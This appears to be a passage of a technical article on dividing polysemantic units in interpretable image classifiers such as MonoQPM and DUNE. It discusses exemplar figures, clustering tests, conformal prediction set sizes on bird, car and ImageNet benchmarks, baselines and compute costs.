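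The methods differ in what they group, which labels they require and what happens to the classifier's output.

| Method | What it groups | Labels needed | Does the output change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoQPM | Images, by the active fraction of earlier channels | Classes | Scores change, but the top class doesn't |
| Clustering baseline | Classes, by their weights in the dense head | None beyond the trained head | Scores change, but the top class doesn't |
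| PURE | The 100 strongest images, by contributions to the unit | None | No |
| Channel disentangling | Nothing; it compares two class averages of contributions | Classes | No |
| DUNE | The strongest positions, by contributions to the unit | None | No |
| Concept Splitting | Concept vectors, with a sparse autoencoder | Classes and broad concepts | Yes, because it trains a new model |

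## What do exemplar images and activation plots show about a split?

Norrenbrock and colleagues illustrate MonoQPM with figures of individual units, each combining example photographs with a plot of the network's internal activations. These figures, which they call feature splits, show how the method divided polysemantic units. Showing feature splitting, where several units represent one concept, needs a different layout.

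### Reading the figure of a divided unit

The upper part of each figure shows one training image for each class in each concept. In the figure for the seabird-and-sparrow unit, the Glaucous-winged Gull appears once, with the purple border of the seabird concept, and the sparrows have yellow borders. The Parakeet Auklet belongs to both concepts, so it appears twice, both times with a border in both colours. A red square on each image marks where the unit fired most strongly.

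The caption under each image has two lines. This one is invented, except for the auklet's averages of 66% and 34%:

`3.1_1 Parakeet Auklet`
`0.66 0.34 0.97`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | The unit's activation on this image |
| _1 | The concept that the image illustrates, counting from 0 (here, sparrows) |
| 0.66 and 0.34 | The average probabilities that images of this class belong to concepts 0 and 1 |
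| 0.97 | The probability that this particular image belongs to concept 1 |

This photograph belongs with the sparrows, although auklets as a class are closer to the seabirds. The activation has meaning only relative to the unit's resting level, which can be below zero because QPM rescales its units before the last phase of training.

The plot in the lower part has one dot per training image, placed along the single direction that best separates the unit's classes. Each class also has a box that covers the middle half of its images, with a line at the median. The colour of the dots depends on the class averages, so every auklet dot is 66% purple and 34% yellow. Only a dot's position shows where an individual auklet photograph belongs.

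The positions can also explain an average like 66%. Suppose there are 30 auklet photographs. If 20 are among the seabirds and 10 among the sparrows, the box stretches across the empty gap between the clusters. This pattern suggests that different photographs show different concepts. If all 30 are close to the boundary, the box is narrow and lies in the gap, which suggests that auklets look like something in between. If only 6 of the 30 were among the sparrows, the box would stay entirely on the seabird side and hide that minority.

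The example images may not be typical. For each class, Norrenbrock and colleagues choose the image with the highest probability of belonging to the concept, which is often the one farthest from the other cluster. In the earlier example, gulls average −2 and sparrows +2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two groups are equally large, an image at −0.2 has a 96% probability of belonging with the gulls, and at −1 the probability rounds to 100%. A last number close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that an image is a good example of its concept.

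### Two peaks can just mean "on" and "off"

A histogram of the unit's own activation looks similar to this plot but answers a different question. In *QPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues use such histograms to measure how clearly a unit switches between two states. They fit two bell curves, $g_1$ and $g_2$, to a unit's activations and calculate its *contrastiveness*:

$$1 - \int \min\big(g_1(t),\, g_2(t)\big)\,dt .$$

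The integral is the area the two curves share. Identical curves score 0%, and curves that don't overlap score 100%. On CUB-2011, the average score was 96.0% for QPM and 74.4% for the dense ResNet-50. If the two curves are equally wide, these scores correspond to peaks about 4.1 and 2.3 standard deviations apart.

The peaks in a high-contrastiveness histogram usually represent images on which the unit is off and images on which it is on, but they don't show how many concepts turn it on. Suppose the unit for white heads and streaked backs has an activation of about 3.0 on both gulls and sparrows, and 0.2 on everything else. Its histogram has two peaks, and both concepts are in the upper one. A unit that detects only white heads could have the same histogram.

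| | Histogram of activations | MonoQPM plot |
|---|---|---|
| Images | All classes | Correctly classified training images from the unit's own classes |
| Horizontal axis | How strongly the unit fires | Which earlier channels are active |
| Two groups suggest | Off and on | Two patterns that activate the unit |

The MonoQPM plot therefore looks mostly inside the upper peak of the histogram. Even there, two groups are only candidates for two concepts.

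### Would new images form the same clusters?

Because MonoQPM uses the class labels to choose the direction, the plot will show some separation even if the classes don't really differ. The QPM was also trained on the same photographs, so its earlier layers may separate them more cleanly than they would new photographs. Norrenbrock and colleagues don't report a failure of this kind; I infer the concern from how the method works.

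The size of the problem depends on how many principal components the method keeps. Even if the components of 600 images were random numbers with no relation to their 20 classes, discriminant analysis would still find a direction along which the classes seemed to differ. The table gives the approximate ratio of between-class to within-class variation, calculated from random-matrix theory.

| Components kept | Ratio from noise alone |
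|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 16 |

The ratio in the gull-and-sparrow example was also 16. Noise wouldn't come close to that with 30 components, but could match it with 500. MonoQPM sets the number of components by the participation ratio, so a reader needs to know how many components it used to judge how much separation could be due to chance.

A direct check would be to add held-out images to the plot, keeping the components, the direction and the bell curves from the training images. CUB-2011 has 5,794 test images, or about 580 for a unit that serves 20 species. If the concepts are real, the gap should stay mostly empty and each class should stay in about the same place.

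One could also leave a whole species, such as the Glaucous-winged Gull, out of the analysis. If its photographs still end up among the other white seabirds, the direction reflects something these birds share. That could still be the water behind them, so this check can rule out chance but not a shared background.

In the experiment with birds and cars, MonoQPM always put the two into different concepts when a unit was used for both, with three backbones. The analysis used the class labels but no information about which classes were birds, and noise would be very unlikely to separate them so consistently. This is good evidence for the divisions between birds and cars, but finer divisions, such as gulls from sparrows, have less support.

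### When a division goes too far

The figures in *MonoQPM* include some divisions that may have caused feature splitting.

One unit's classes form two clear clusters in the plot, white water birds and birds that resemble flycatchers. But in the photographs, the unit might be responding to every bird's eye. Norrenbrock and colleagues say that it could detect either the eye or some trait specific to each group, and that looking at the images can't show which. The clusters can't show which either, because other parts of the birds may cause the internal activations to differ. Covering the eyes in photographs from both groups would help. If the unit kept firing on one group, a shared eye detector would be a poor explanation. If it stopped firing on both, the eye would matter in both groups, although the unit might still detect two kinds of eye.

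Another figure shows the CUBCars unit mentioned earlier, in which two of the three concepts have the same cars. Every car class appears twice with the same two-coloured border, and Norrenbrock and colleagues note that the unit is effectively divided only once.

MonoQPM infers which concept is present from the class scores, so two concepts with identical lists of classes have the same activation on every image. The method has produced exact duplicates. They don't change the class scores, but an explanation that lists both would make one piece of evidence look like two. Merging concepts that have the same classes before counting the concepts in a figure avoids this.

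The single-class concepts in the aircraft model, which may arise because those classes have less in common, are harder to judge. The figure shows one image per class for each concept, so these concepts have only one photograph each. Such a concept could represent an unusual tail, a paint scheme or the entire aircraft. More photographs of the same class would help, as would photographs of other aircraft with the same tail.

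### Showing several units with one concept

To find feature splitting, one needs to compare how several units respond to the same images. If each unit's strongest images are on a separate page, two units for spread wings might produce one page of birds seen from above and another of birds seen from below. Each page would look like a clean concept, and neither would show that the two units are related.

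*QPM*, by Norrenbrock and colleagues, lays out its figures more usefully. Each row is a test image, each column is one of the class's five units, and each cell shows where that unit fired. In the grid for the Bronzed Cowbird, the model recognises the species when all five units' patterns are visible, including the red eye, but can confuse it with the Shiny Cowbird when the eye is not visible.

The brightness scale in these grids is the same throughout a column. This matters because if each cell had its own scale, even a silent unit would seem to have a bright spot. Different forms of feature splitting should then produce different patterns:

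| What the units represent | Pattern in the grid |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | Both units are bright in the same rows and at the same place |
| Sub-cases | In each row that shows the concept, one unit is bright and the other is dark |
| A continuum | With the rows in order of pose, the bright cells form a diagonal band |
| Fragments within a picture | Both units are bright in the same rows, on neighbouring patches of one surface |
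| Separate concepts on the same birds | Both units are bright in the same rows, but on different parts of the bird |

A grid that shows only one class's units will miss many splits, because the head may assign the fragments of a concept to different classes. The similarity and overlap tests described earlier are a better way to choose the units for the columns. The rows should include images from the whole activation range of every suspected unit, and some images that show the concept but activate none of those units.

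One could apply this layout to an aircraft classifier. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 latents on the last feature maps of a ConvNeXt network. One latent responded mainly to fuselage windows on business jets, and another mainly to those on commercial airliners. Of the 50 image patches that activated each latent most, 90% showed Gulfstream jets for the first latent and 78% showed the Boeing 737 for the second.

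These could be two sub-cases of "fuselage windows", although Sharma doesn't describe them that way. The strongest patches don't show whether the business-jet latent also responds weakly to airliners. A grid with both kinds of aircraft, including photographs that activate the latents only moderately, would help answer that. The patches also don't show whether the classifier treats the two kinds of window as different concepts, which would need a test of how it uses the two latents.

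Sharma's experiments also show that a latent can point to an important part of the picture without being important by itself. For eight latents, chosen partly because they were easy to interpret, she blurred the area around the strongest patch. This lowered the correct class's score by 4.5 on average and changed the prediction in 22% of cases, compared with 1.1 and 4.5% when she blurred a random area of the same size. Switching off the latent everywhere in the picture lowered the score by only 0.1 and never changed the prediction. Feature splitting could explain this difference, because other latents might still represent the same windows. But blurring also removes every other concept in that area, so the experiment doesn't show that several latents represent the same concept.

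### What the strongest images leave out

Most pages of exemplar images show only the images that activate a unit most strongly. Suppose a unit fires on 300 gulls and 200 sparrows, but more strongly on the gulls. The top nine images might all be gulls, and the unit would seem to detect one concept. A random sample of nine from the 500 images would have only a 1% chance of including no sparrows.

Rare concepts are easy to overlook in a small sample of images. If a concept accounts for only 5% of the images that activate a unit, a random sample of nine has a 63% chance of containing no examples of it. A sample of 59 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A good page of exemplars would combine a few of the strongest images with random ones from the middle and lower parts of the activation range. It would also include images on which the unit almost fires, since these may reveal cases that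 it misses. MonoQPM partly avoids the problem by showing every class that uses the unit.

Exemplars help people predict what a unit will respond to. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports experiments in which participants saw reference images for a unit and chose which of two new images activated it strongly. With synthetic reference images, generated to activate the unit as much as possible, they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With real photographs, they were more accurate, faster and more confident. This advantage held for experts and lay people, and in most layers of the network.

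Someone can score well on this task without having found all of a unit's concepts. Suppose 60% of a unit's strong activations come from gulls and 40% from sparrows, and a participant has seen only gulls. If they always recognise the gulls and guess on the sparrows, their expected score is $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$. The task is even less suited to finding feature splitting. Someone who has learned that a unit detects wings seen from above could answer every question about it correctly without knowing that another unit detects wings seen from below.

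Exemplars can also draw attention to the wrong object. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models the five images that most activated a latent and asked for a description. One latent seemed to detect branches with small berries, but the model's description was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", apparently because there was a bird in the strongest images.

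To study this error, the researchers examined the 300 latents for which this method and an alternative differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active area. The model InternVL3 described a background latent as an animal in 125 of the 300 cases when it saw whole images with a heatmap on top, and in 19 when everything outside the active area was hidden. The rates would probably be lower for randomly chosen latents, and people might make fewer such mistakes.

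However, hiding the surroundings can make descriptions of a latent less accurate. Ferrando and colleagues also generated pictures from the descriptions and tested whether these activated the latent more than random photographs did. For Gemma 3, the generated pictures did so in 79% of comparisons when the descriptions came from whole images with heatmaps, but in 72% when the surroundings were hidden. It therefore seems sensible to show each exemplar both in full and with only the active area visible.

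Even the active area may not contain the pattern that made the unit fire, because vision transformers exchange information between all parts of an image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* describes a latent for "despair" in the vision model CLIP whose activation was highest on an empty patch of floor. Tracing the activation back through the network showed that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had caused it.

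The researchers checked 100 latents in each layer by hand and found that such mismatches were rare in the early layers but affected about 14% of latents in layer 22. They also started with a blank image and added patches of the original one by one. The latent's activation recovered faster when they started with the patches that had contributed most to it rather than those with the highest activation.

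The red squares in MonoQPM's figures are probably more reliable for a ResNet, which combines information more gradually from neighbouring positions. But QPM also works with transformers, and Norrenbrock and colleagues found that heatmaps for a small Swin transformer varied greatly in quality. One unit's maps mostly highlighted a consistent part of the bird, while another's were hard to interpret. The plot of internal activations doesn't depend on these maps, so it can still show clusters when the red squares are misleading. But it is less reliable for Swin than for a ResNet, because Swin doesn't use the ReLUs on which MonoQPM's description of an image is based.

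## Does dividing units make a better classifier?

Dividing a QPM's polysemantic units can't make it more accurate, because MonoQPM's inference rule keeps the top prediction the same. But the rule lowers the scores of classes that gained from interference, so the model may become better at ruling out wrong answers. Norrenbrock and colleagues test this by letting the model answer with a set of classes instead of one.

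### Answering with a set

*Conformal prediction* turns a classifier's output into a set of classes that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, called the *coverage*. Suppose we want 90% coverage for bird photographs. We set aside some labelled photographs for calibration and look up the probability the model gave the correct species in each. If that probability was at least 0.10 in 90% of them, the set for a new photograph contains every species to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.10. The set should include the correct species about 90% of the time, provided the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration ones.

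A poor classifier can also reach 90% coverage, but only with larger prediction sets, so smaller sets at equal coverage indicate a better model. Norrenbrock and colleagues used ten test images per class for calibration, which is 2,000 of the 5,794 test images in CUB-2011.

The tests of MonoQPM measure only the size of the sets, but the similarity of the classes in a set can also matter to a person using it. Four similar black birds may be easier to work with than two unrelated species. In *CHiQPM*, Norrenbrock and colleagues build sets from the classes that share the most active units with the predicted class. For a Bronzed Cowbird whose red eye was hardly visible, the model returned a set of black birds that included the correct species.

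### Two scores, and why one reacts to interference

The method in the example is THR, short for threshold. Another method, Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS), adds up probabilities instead. If $p_y$ is the probability of class $y$, the two methods score how badly the class fits as

$$s_{\text{THR}}(y) = -p_y, \qquad s_{\text{APS}}(y) = \sum_{i \,:\, p_i \ge p_y} p_i .$$

A class is included in the set if its score is no higher than a cut-off, which is calculated from the scores of the correct classes in the calibration images. THR works well when only average coverage matters, while APS is designed to maintain coverage on difficult images as well.

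In the example below, a unit for gulls and sparrows fires at 3.0 on a gull and raises the scores of ten sparrow species. The probabilities are invented, and the cut-offs are 0.10 for THR and 0.90 for APS.

| | Without interference | With interference |
|---|---|---|
| Western Gull | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Second gull | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Third gull | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Each of ten sparrows | about 0.001 | about 0.017 |
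| Other 187 species together | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Size of the THR set | 2 | 2 |
| Size of the APS set | 2 | 11 |

No sparrow comes near the THR cut-off, so the THR set stays the same. But some probability moves from the gulls to the sparrows, so APS has to include more classes before the sum reaches 0.90, and its set grows to three gulls and eight sparrows. In practice each model gets its own cut-offs, which would change the exact sizes.

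To avoid choosing one coverage, Norrenbrock and colleagues report *fuzziness*. Let $S$ be the calibration scores and $y^*$ the correct class. Then

$$\pi_y = \frac{\#\{s' \in S : s' \ge s(y)\} + 1}{|S| + 1}, \qquad \text{fuzziness} = \sum_{y \ne y^*} \pi_y .$$

If 4 of 99 calibration scores are at least as high as a wrong class's score, then $\pi_y$ is 0.05 and the class enters the set only when the target coverage is about 95% or more. Adding up these values gives roughly the number of wrong classes in the set, averaged over all coverages from 0 to 100%. A fuzziness of 2.75 means the set contains about 2.75 wrong classes on average, so lower is better.

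### Results for ResNet-50

Each QPM in this comparison has 50 units and uses five of them for each class. The dense model is the ordinary network before its conversion to a QPM.

| | CUB-2011 | Stanford Cars | CUBCars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts per unit | 2.58 | 2.38 | 2.64 | 4.93 |
| APS fuzziness, QPM | 2.75 | 1.92 | 3.82 | 20.46 |
| APS fuzziness, MonoQPM | 1.97 | 1.47 | 2.69 | 16.45 |
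| APS fuzziness, dense model | 2.05 | 1.48 | 3.05 | 5.49 |
| THR fuzziness, QPM | 1.18 | 0.75 | 1.31 | 9.73 |
| THR fuzziness, MonoQPM | 1.03 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 9.33 |
| THR fuzziness, dense model | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 2.15 |

Dividing the units lowered APS fuzziness by 20% to 30% and THR fuzziness by 4% to 13%. The larger effect on APS would be expected if the division mainly removes interference from unlikely classes. On ImageNet at 88% coverage, MonoQPM's APS sets were 34% smaller than QPM's. APS fuzziness on ImageNet fell by only 20%, so 88% is one of the more favourable coverages.

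Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that MonoQPM beats even the dense model on APS for birds, cars and the mixture of both. The margin on Stanford Cars is only 0.01, and the paper gives no standard deviations for these averages. The dense model is far ahead on THR on every dataset. On ImageNet it is also far ahead on APS, and dividing the units closes only about a quarter of the gap in APS fuzziness.

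The cross-entropy loss on test images hardly changed, and the share of images with the correct class among the top five changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on every dataset. So dividing the units makes sets smaller without ranking many correct classes higher.

The improvement appears across heads of different sizes. When the researchers varied the number of units and the number per class, APS fuzziness fell for every combination on all four datasets (the fourth was the aircraft benchmark). On average, it fell to between 74% and 81% of the undivided model's value. THR fuzziness fell for 88% to 100% of the combinations, depending on the dataset.

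### Do the new units group similar classes?

Norrenbrock and colleagues also measure *Concept Classes Similarity*, because smaller sets don't show that each new unit detects one concept. For each concept, they average the similarity between every pair of classes that share it, then average the results over all concepts.

On CUBCars, two classes have a similarity of 1 if they are both birds or both cars, and 0 otherwise. A unit used for 30 bird classes and 10 car classes has 780 class pairs, of which 480 match, so it scores 0.62. The undivided ResNet-50 QPM also averages 0.62. MonoQPM averages 1.00 because it always separates birds from cars. With ResNet-34 and Inception-v3, the average also rose to 1.00, from 0.57 and 0.56 respectively.

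If a unit's classes were grouped at random, the expected similarity would stay at about 0.62, since any two classes would be equally likely to end up together. However, the measure can't detect excessive division. Cutting a group of birds in half leaves the score at 1.00 even if both halves represent the same concept, which would be feature splitting, where several units represent one concept.

Two other versions of the measure don't need the mixed dataset. One compares bird species by the 312 human-labelled attributes in CUB-2011, and its average rose from 0.64 to 0.70. The other hides everything outside the unit's active area, uses DINOv3 to describe what remains, and compares the average descriptions of the classes. Its score rose from 0.28 to 0.39 on CUB-2011 and from 0.18 to 0.26 on CUBCars. The gains are modest, and they don't show how many concepts a unit has.

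### The simple baseline comes close

The clustering baseline groups classes by their weights in the dense model's head. With an average of two concepts per unit, it compares with MonoQPM as follows.

| | APS, baseline | APS, MonoQPM | THR, baseline | THR, MonoQPM | Loss, baseline | Loss, MonoQPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-2011 | 2.00 | 1.97 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Cars | 1.39 | 1.47 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
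| CUBCars | 2.71 | 2.69 | 1.15 | 1.18 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet | 17.03 | 16.45 | 10.2 | 9.33 | 1.39 | 1.36 |

The baseline achieves 96% of MonoQPM's APS improvement on CUB-2011, 98% on CUBCars and 86% on ImageNet. On Stanford Cars it does better than MonoQPM, and with three concepts per unit it reaches 1.32. That version also has the highest DINOv3 similarity, 0.45 on CUB-2011 and 0.32 on CUBCars, though smaller groups of similar classes make a high value easier to reach.

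Most of the APS improvement therefore comes from separating dissimilar classes, which doesn't require knowing what the unit detects. MonoQPM's advantage is that it worsens other measures less. On ImageNet, the baseline raises THR fuzziness above the undivided model's 9.73, while MonoQPM lowers it. The baseline also increases the loss on CUB-2011, Stanford Cars and ImageNet. CUBCars makes similar classes easy to identify, and without it the baseline's THR results are less reliable. On the aircraft benchmark, the baseline improved THR fuzziness for only 6% of the head sizes, compared with 94% for MonoQPM.

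Other backbones give mixed results. With ResNet-34, MonoQPM lowered both kinds of fuzziness on the birds, the cars and the mixture. With Inception-v3, APS fuzziness fell on all three, but THR fuzziness on Stanford Cars rose slightly, from 1.50 to 1.53, and the loss on CUB-2011 rose from 0.85 to 0.89.

The small Swin transformer is the weakest case. On CUB-2011, APS fuzziness fell from 1.56 to 1.38, but THR fuzziness rose from 1.33 to 1.36 and the loss rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Norrenbrock and colleagues suspect that Swin's lack of ReLUs is the cause. But the baseline doesn't depend on ReLUs and did worse on all three measures, so the description of the images is probably not the only problem.

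### Would any division help?

MonoQPM may shrink the sets partly because its rule lowers only the scores of classes that compete with the top class. The undivided QPM classifies about 85% of bird photographs correctly, and on those, lowering the competing scores usually helps however the classes are grouped.

A uniform increase in confidence doesn't explain why dividing units improved both kinds of fuzziness on CUB-2011. The researchers tested this by dividing all class scores by a constant, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This changes the model's confidence but not the order of the classes. Changing the temperature improved one kind of fuzziness and worsened the other, so no setting could match MonoQPM's improvement in both. However, MonoQPM's rule doesn't treat all classes alike, so the test doesn't rule out a change in confidence that varies by class.

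A random division of equal size would be a better control. Each unit would keep the same number of concepts, and each concept the same number of classes, but the classes would be shuffled between concepts. The inference rule would stay the same. The paper doesn't report this control, although it would need little extra computation because it could reuse the unit activations and class scores from the undivided model.

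Random groups would do harm when the model is wrong. Suppose it mistakes a Glaucous-winged Gull for a Western Gull, and the two species share three units that fire at 3.0 and have a resting level of 0.2. A sensible division keeps the gulls together, so the correct class's score doesn't drop. Random halves would separate them in about half of the units, which would lower that score by $1.5 \times 2.8 = 4.2$ points on average. This should worsen THR especially, because it depends directly on the probability of the correct class.

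The closest evidence is an ablation in which Norrenbrock and colleagues replaced MonoQPM's description of an image with descriptions by DINOv3. The results table, which covers only CUBCars, also includes three rules for choosing the number of concepts.

| How the units were divided | Concepts per unit | THR fuzziness | APS fuzziness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 1 | 1.31 | 3.82 |
| MonoQPM, elbow rule | 2.03 | 1.17 | 2.72 |
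| MonoQPM, usual rule (BIC) | 2.64 | 1.18 | 2.69 |
| MonoQPM, lighter penalty (AIC) | 3.74 | 1.17 | 2.70 |
| DINOv3, active area only | 4.33 | 1.15 | 2.62 |
| DINOv3, patches weighted by the unit's map | 3.08 | 1.31 | 2.92 |
| DINOv3, whole image | 14.56 | 1.64 | 3.70 |

The division based on weighted patches left THR fuzziness unchanged but achieved 80% of MonoQPM's APS improvement. On CUB-2011, the same method made the model worse than no division, raising THR fuzziness from 1.18 to 2.56 and APS fuzziness from 2.75 to 3.52. It found 2.73 concepts per unit, about as many as MonoQPM. Because a bad division can make the model worse, MonoQPM's improvement on birds is unlikely to be an automatic result of the rule. This result doesn't show how much of the improvement a random division would reproduce on the other datasets.

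The table also shows that fuzziness is a poor guide to the number of concepts, since anything from two to more than four per unit gives almost the same result. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that the successful methods all divide the same important units and differ only on units with little effect. That seems plausible, but it means that a method could divide units too far without the performance measures showing it.

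### One concept can look like two

Norrenbrock and colleagues treat lower fuzziness as evidence that the original units were polysemantic. But dividing a unit could lower fuzziness even if the unit detected only one concept.

Suppose a unit detects white heads and adds to the scores of ten gull classes and ten eagle classes, all white-headed. When it fires at 3.0 on an image of a gull, the eagle classes also gain 3.0, as they should, because a white head is evidence for them too. If we replace the unit with one for white-headed gulls and one for white-headed eagles, the rule removes the eagles' points whenever a gull class has the highest score. The sets become smaller because the other units already indicate a gull. But the original unit was not polysemantic, so dividing it has caused feature splitting.

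In their strongest reply, the researchers increased the number of concepts in the baseline step by step. On CUBCars, both kinds of fuzziness had a local minimum at about two concepts per unit, roughly where the baseline separates birds from cars. If every division helped, there would be no minimum. But the white-head unit could produce the same pattern, because separating gulls from eagles would help and separating gulls from other gulls would not.

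To tell the two cases apart, one could divide units that independent evidence suggests represent a single concept. The units that MonoQPM leaves whole would be a good place to start. If dividing them by class similarity lowers fuzziness as much as dividing the others does, the improvement isn't evidence of polysemanticity. For CUBCars, the separation in the internal activations is better evidence than the smaller sets.

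### What an exact division can improve

DUNE divides units without changing the network's output, so it can't change the size of a prediction set. Bağcı and colleagues instead tested whether it improves the units themselves, using two measures on DINOv2. The *C-Score* compares the 100 images that activate a unit most, using the network's representation of the place where the unit fired. *SIM@1* measures how well one concept, chosen for each unit, predicts that unit's activation on new images.

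| DINOv2 units | C-Score | SIM@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.2 | 10.5 |
| Random division | 35.7 | 13.4 |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 |

The random division split each unit's incoming weights into arbitrary groups and produced as many new units as DUNE. It hardly changed the coherence scores, so having more units doesn't explain DUNE's improvement. The MonoQPM experiments lack this kind of control, although it tests how coherent the units are, not how well the classifier predicts.

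The benefit varies between networks. On ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, the C-Score rose from 9.9 to 32.7, but SIM@1 rose only from 18.2 to 18.5. Several sparse autoencoders scored much higher on SIM@1 there, up to 33.0. The images that activate a unit most strongly can therefore become more alike while a single concept still predicts the unit's activation poorly.

More coherent units can be useful even if predictions stay the same. Bağcı and colleagues tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from photo captions generated by the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision by suppressing the units that supported that object. With settings that removed the object from about 54% of captions, DUNE's units preserved 67% of the other objects mentioned. At similar removal rates, the original units preserved 41% and one of the better sparse autoencoders preserved 60%. This experiment was about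 captions, but an interpretable classifier could benefit in the same way when someone switches off a concept to test its effect.

### Computing cost

MonoQPM takes only minutes on the small datasets but almost 12 hours on ImageNet. Fitting the bell curves takes about seven of those hours, and memory use reaches 300 GB, compared with 11 GB for CUB-2011. Norrenbrock and colleagues attribute part of this to unoptimised code that holds the data for all units in memory at once. Since the method treats each unit separately, several machines could share the work. The process runs only once, and the researchers report no extra computation when the divided model classifies images.

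DUNE took 26 to 30 hours on one A100 graphics processor to divide a single layer of DINOv2, again with code that Bağcı and colleagues describe as unoptimised. The new units also increase the network's running time from 374 to 436 milliseconds per batch of 256 images.
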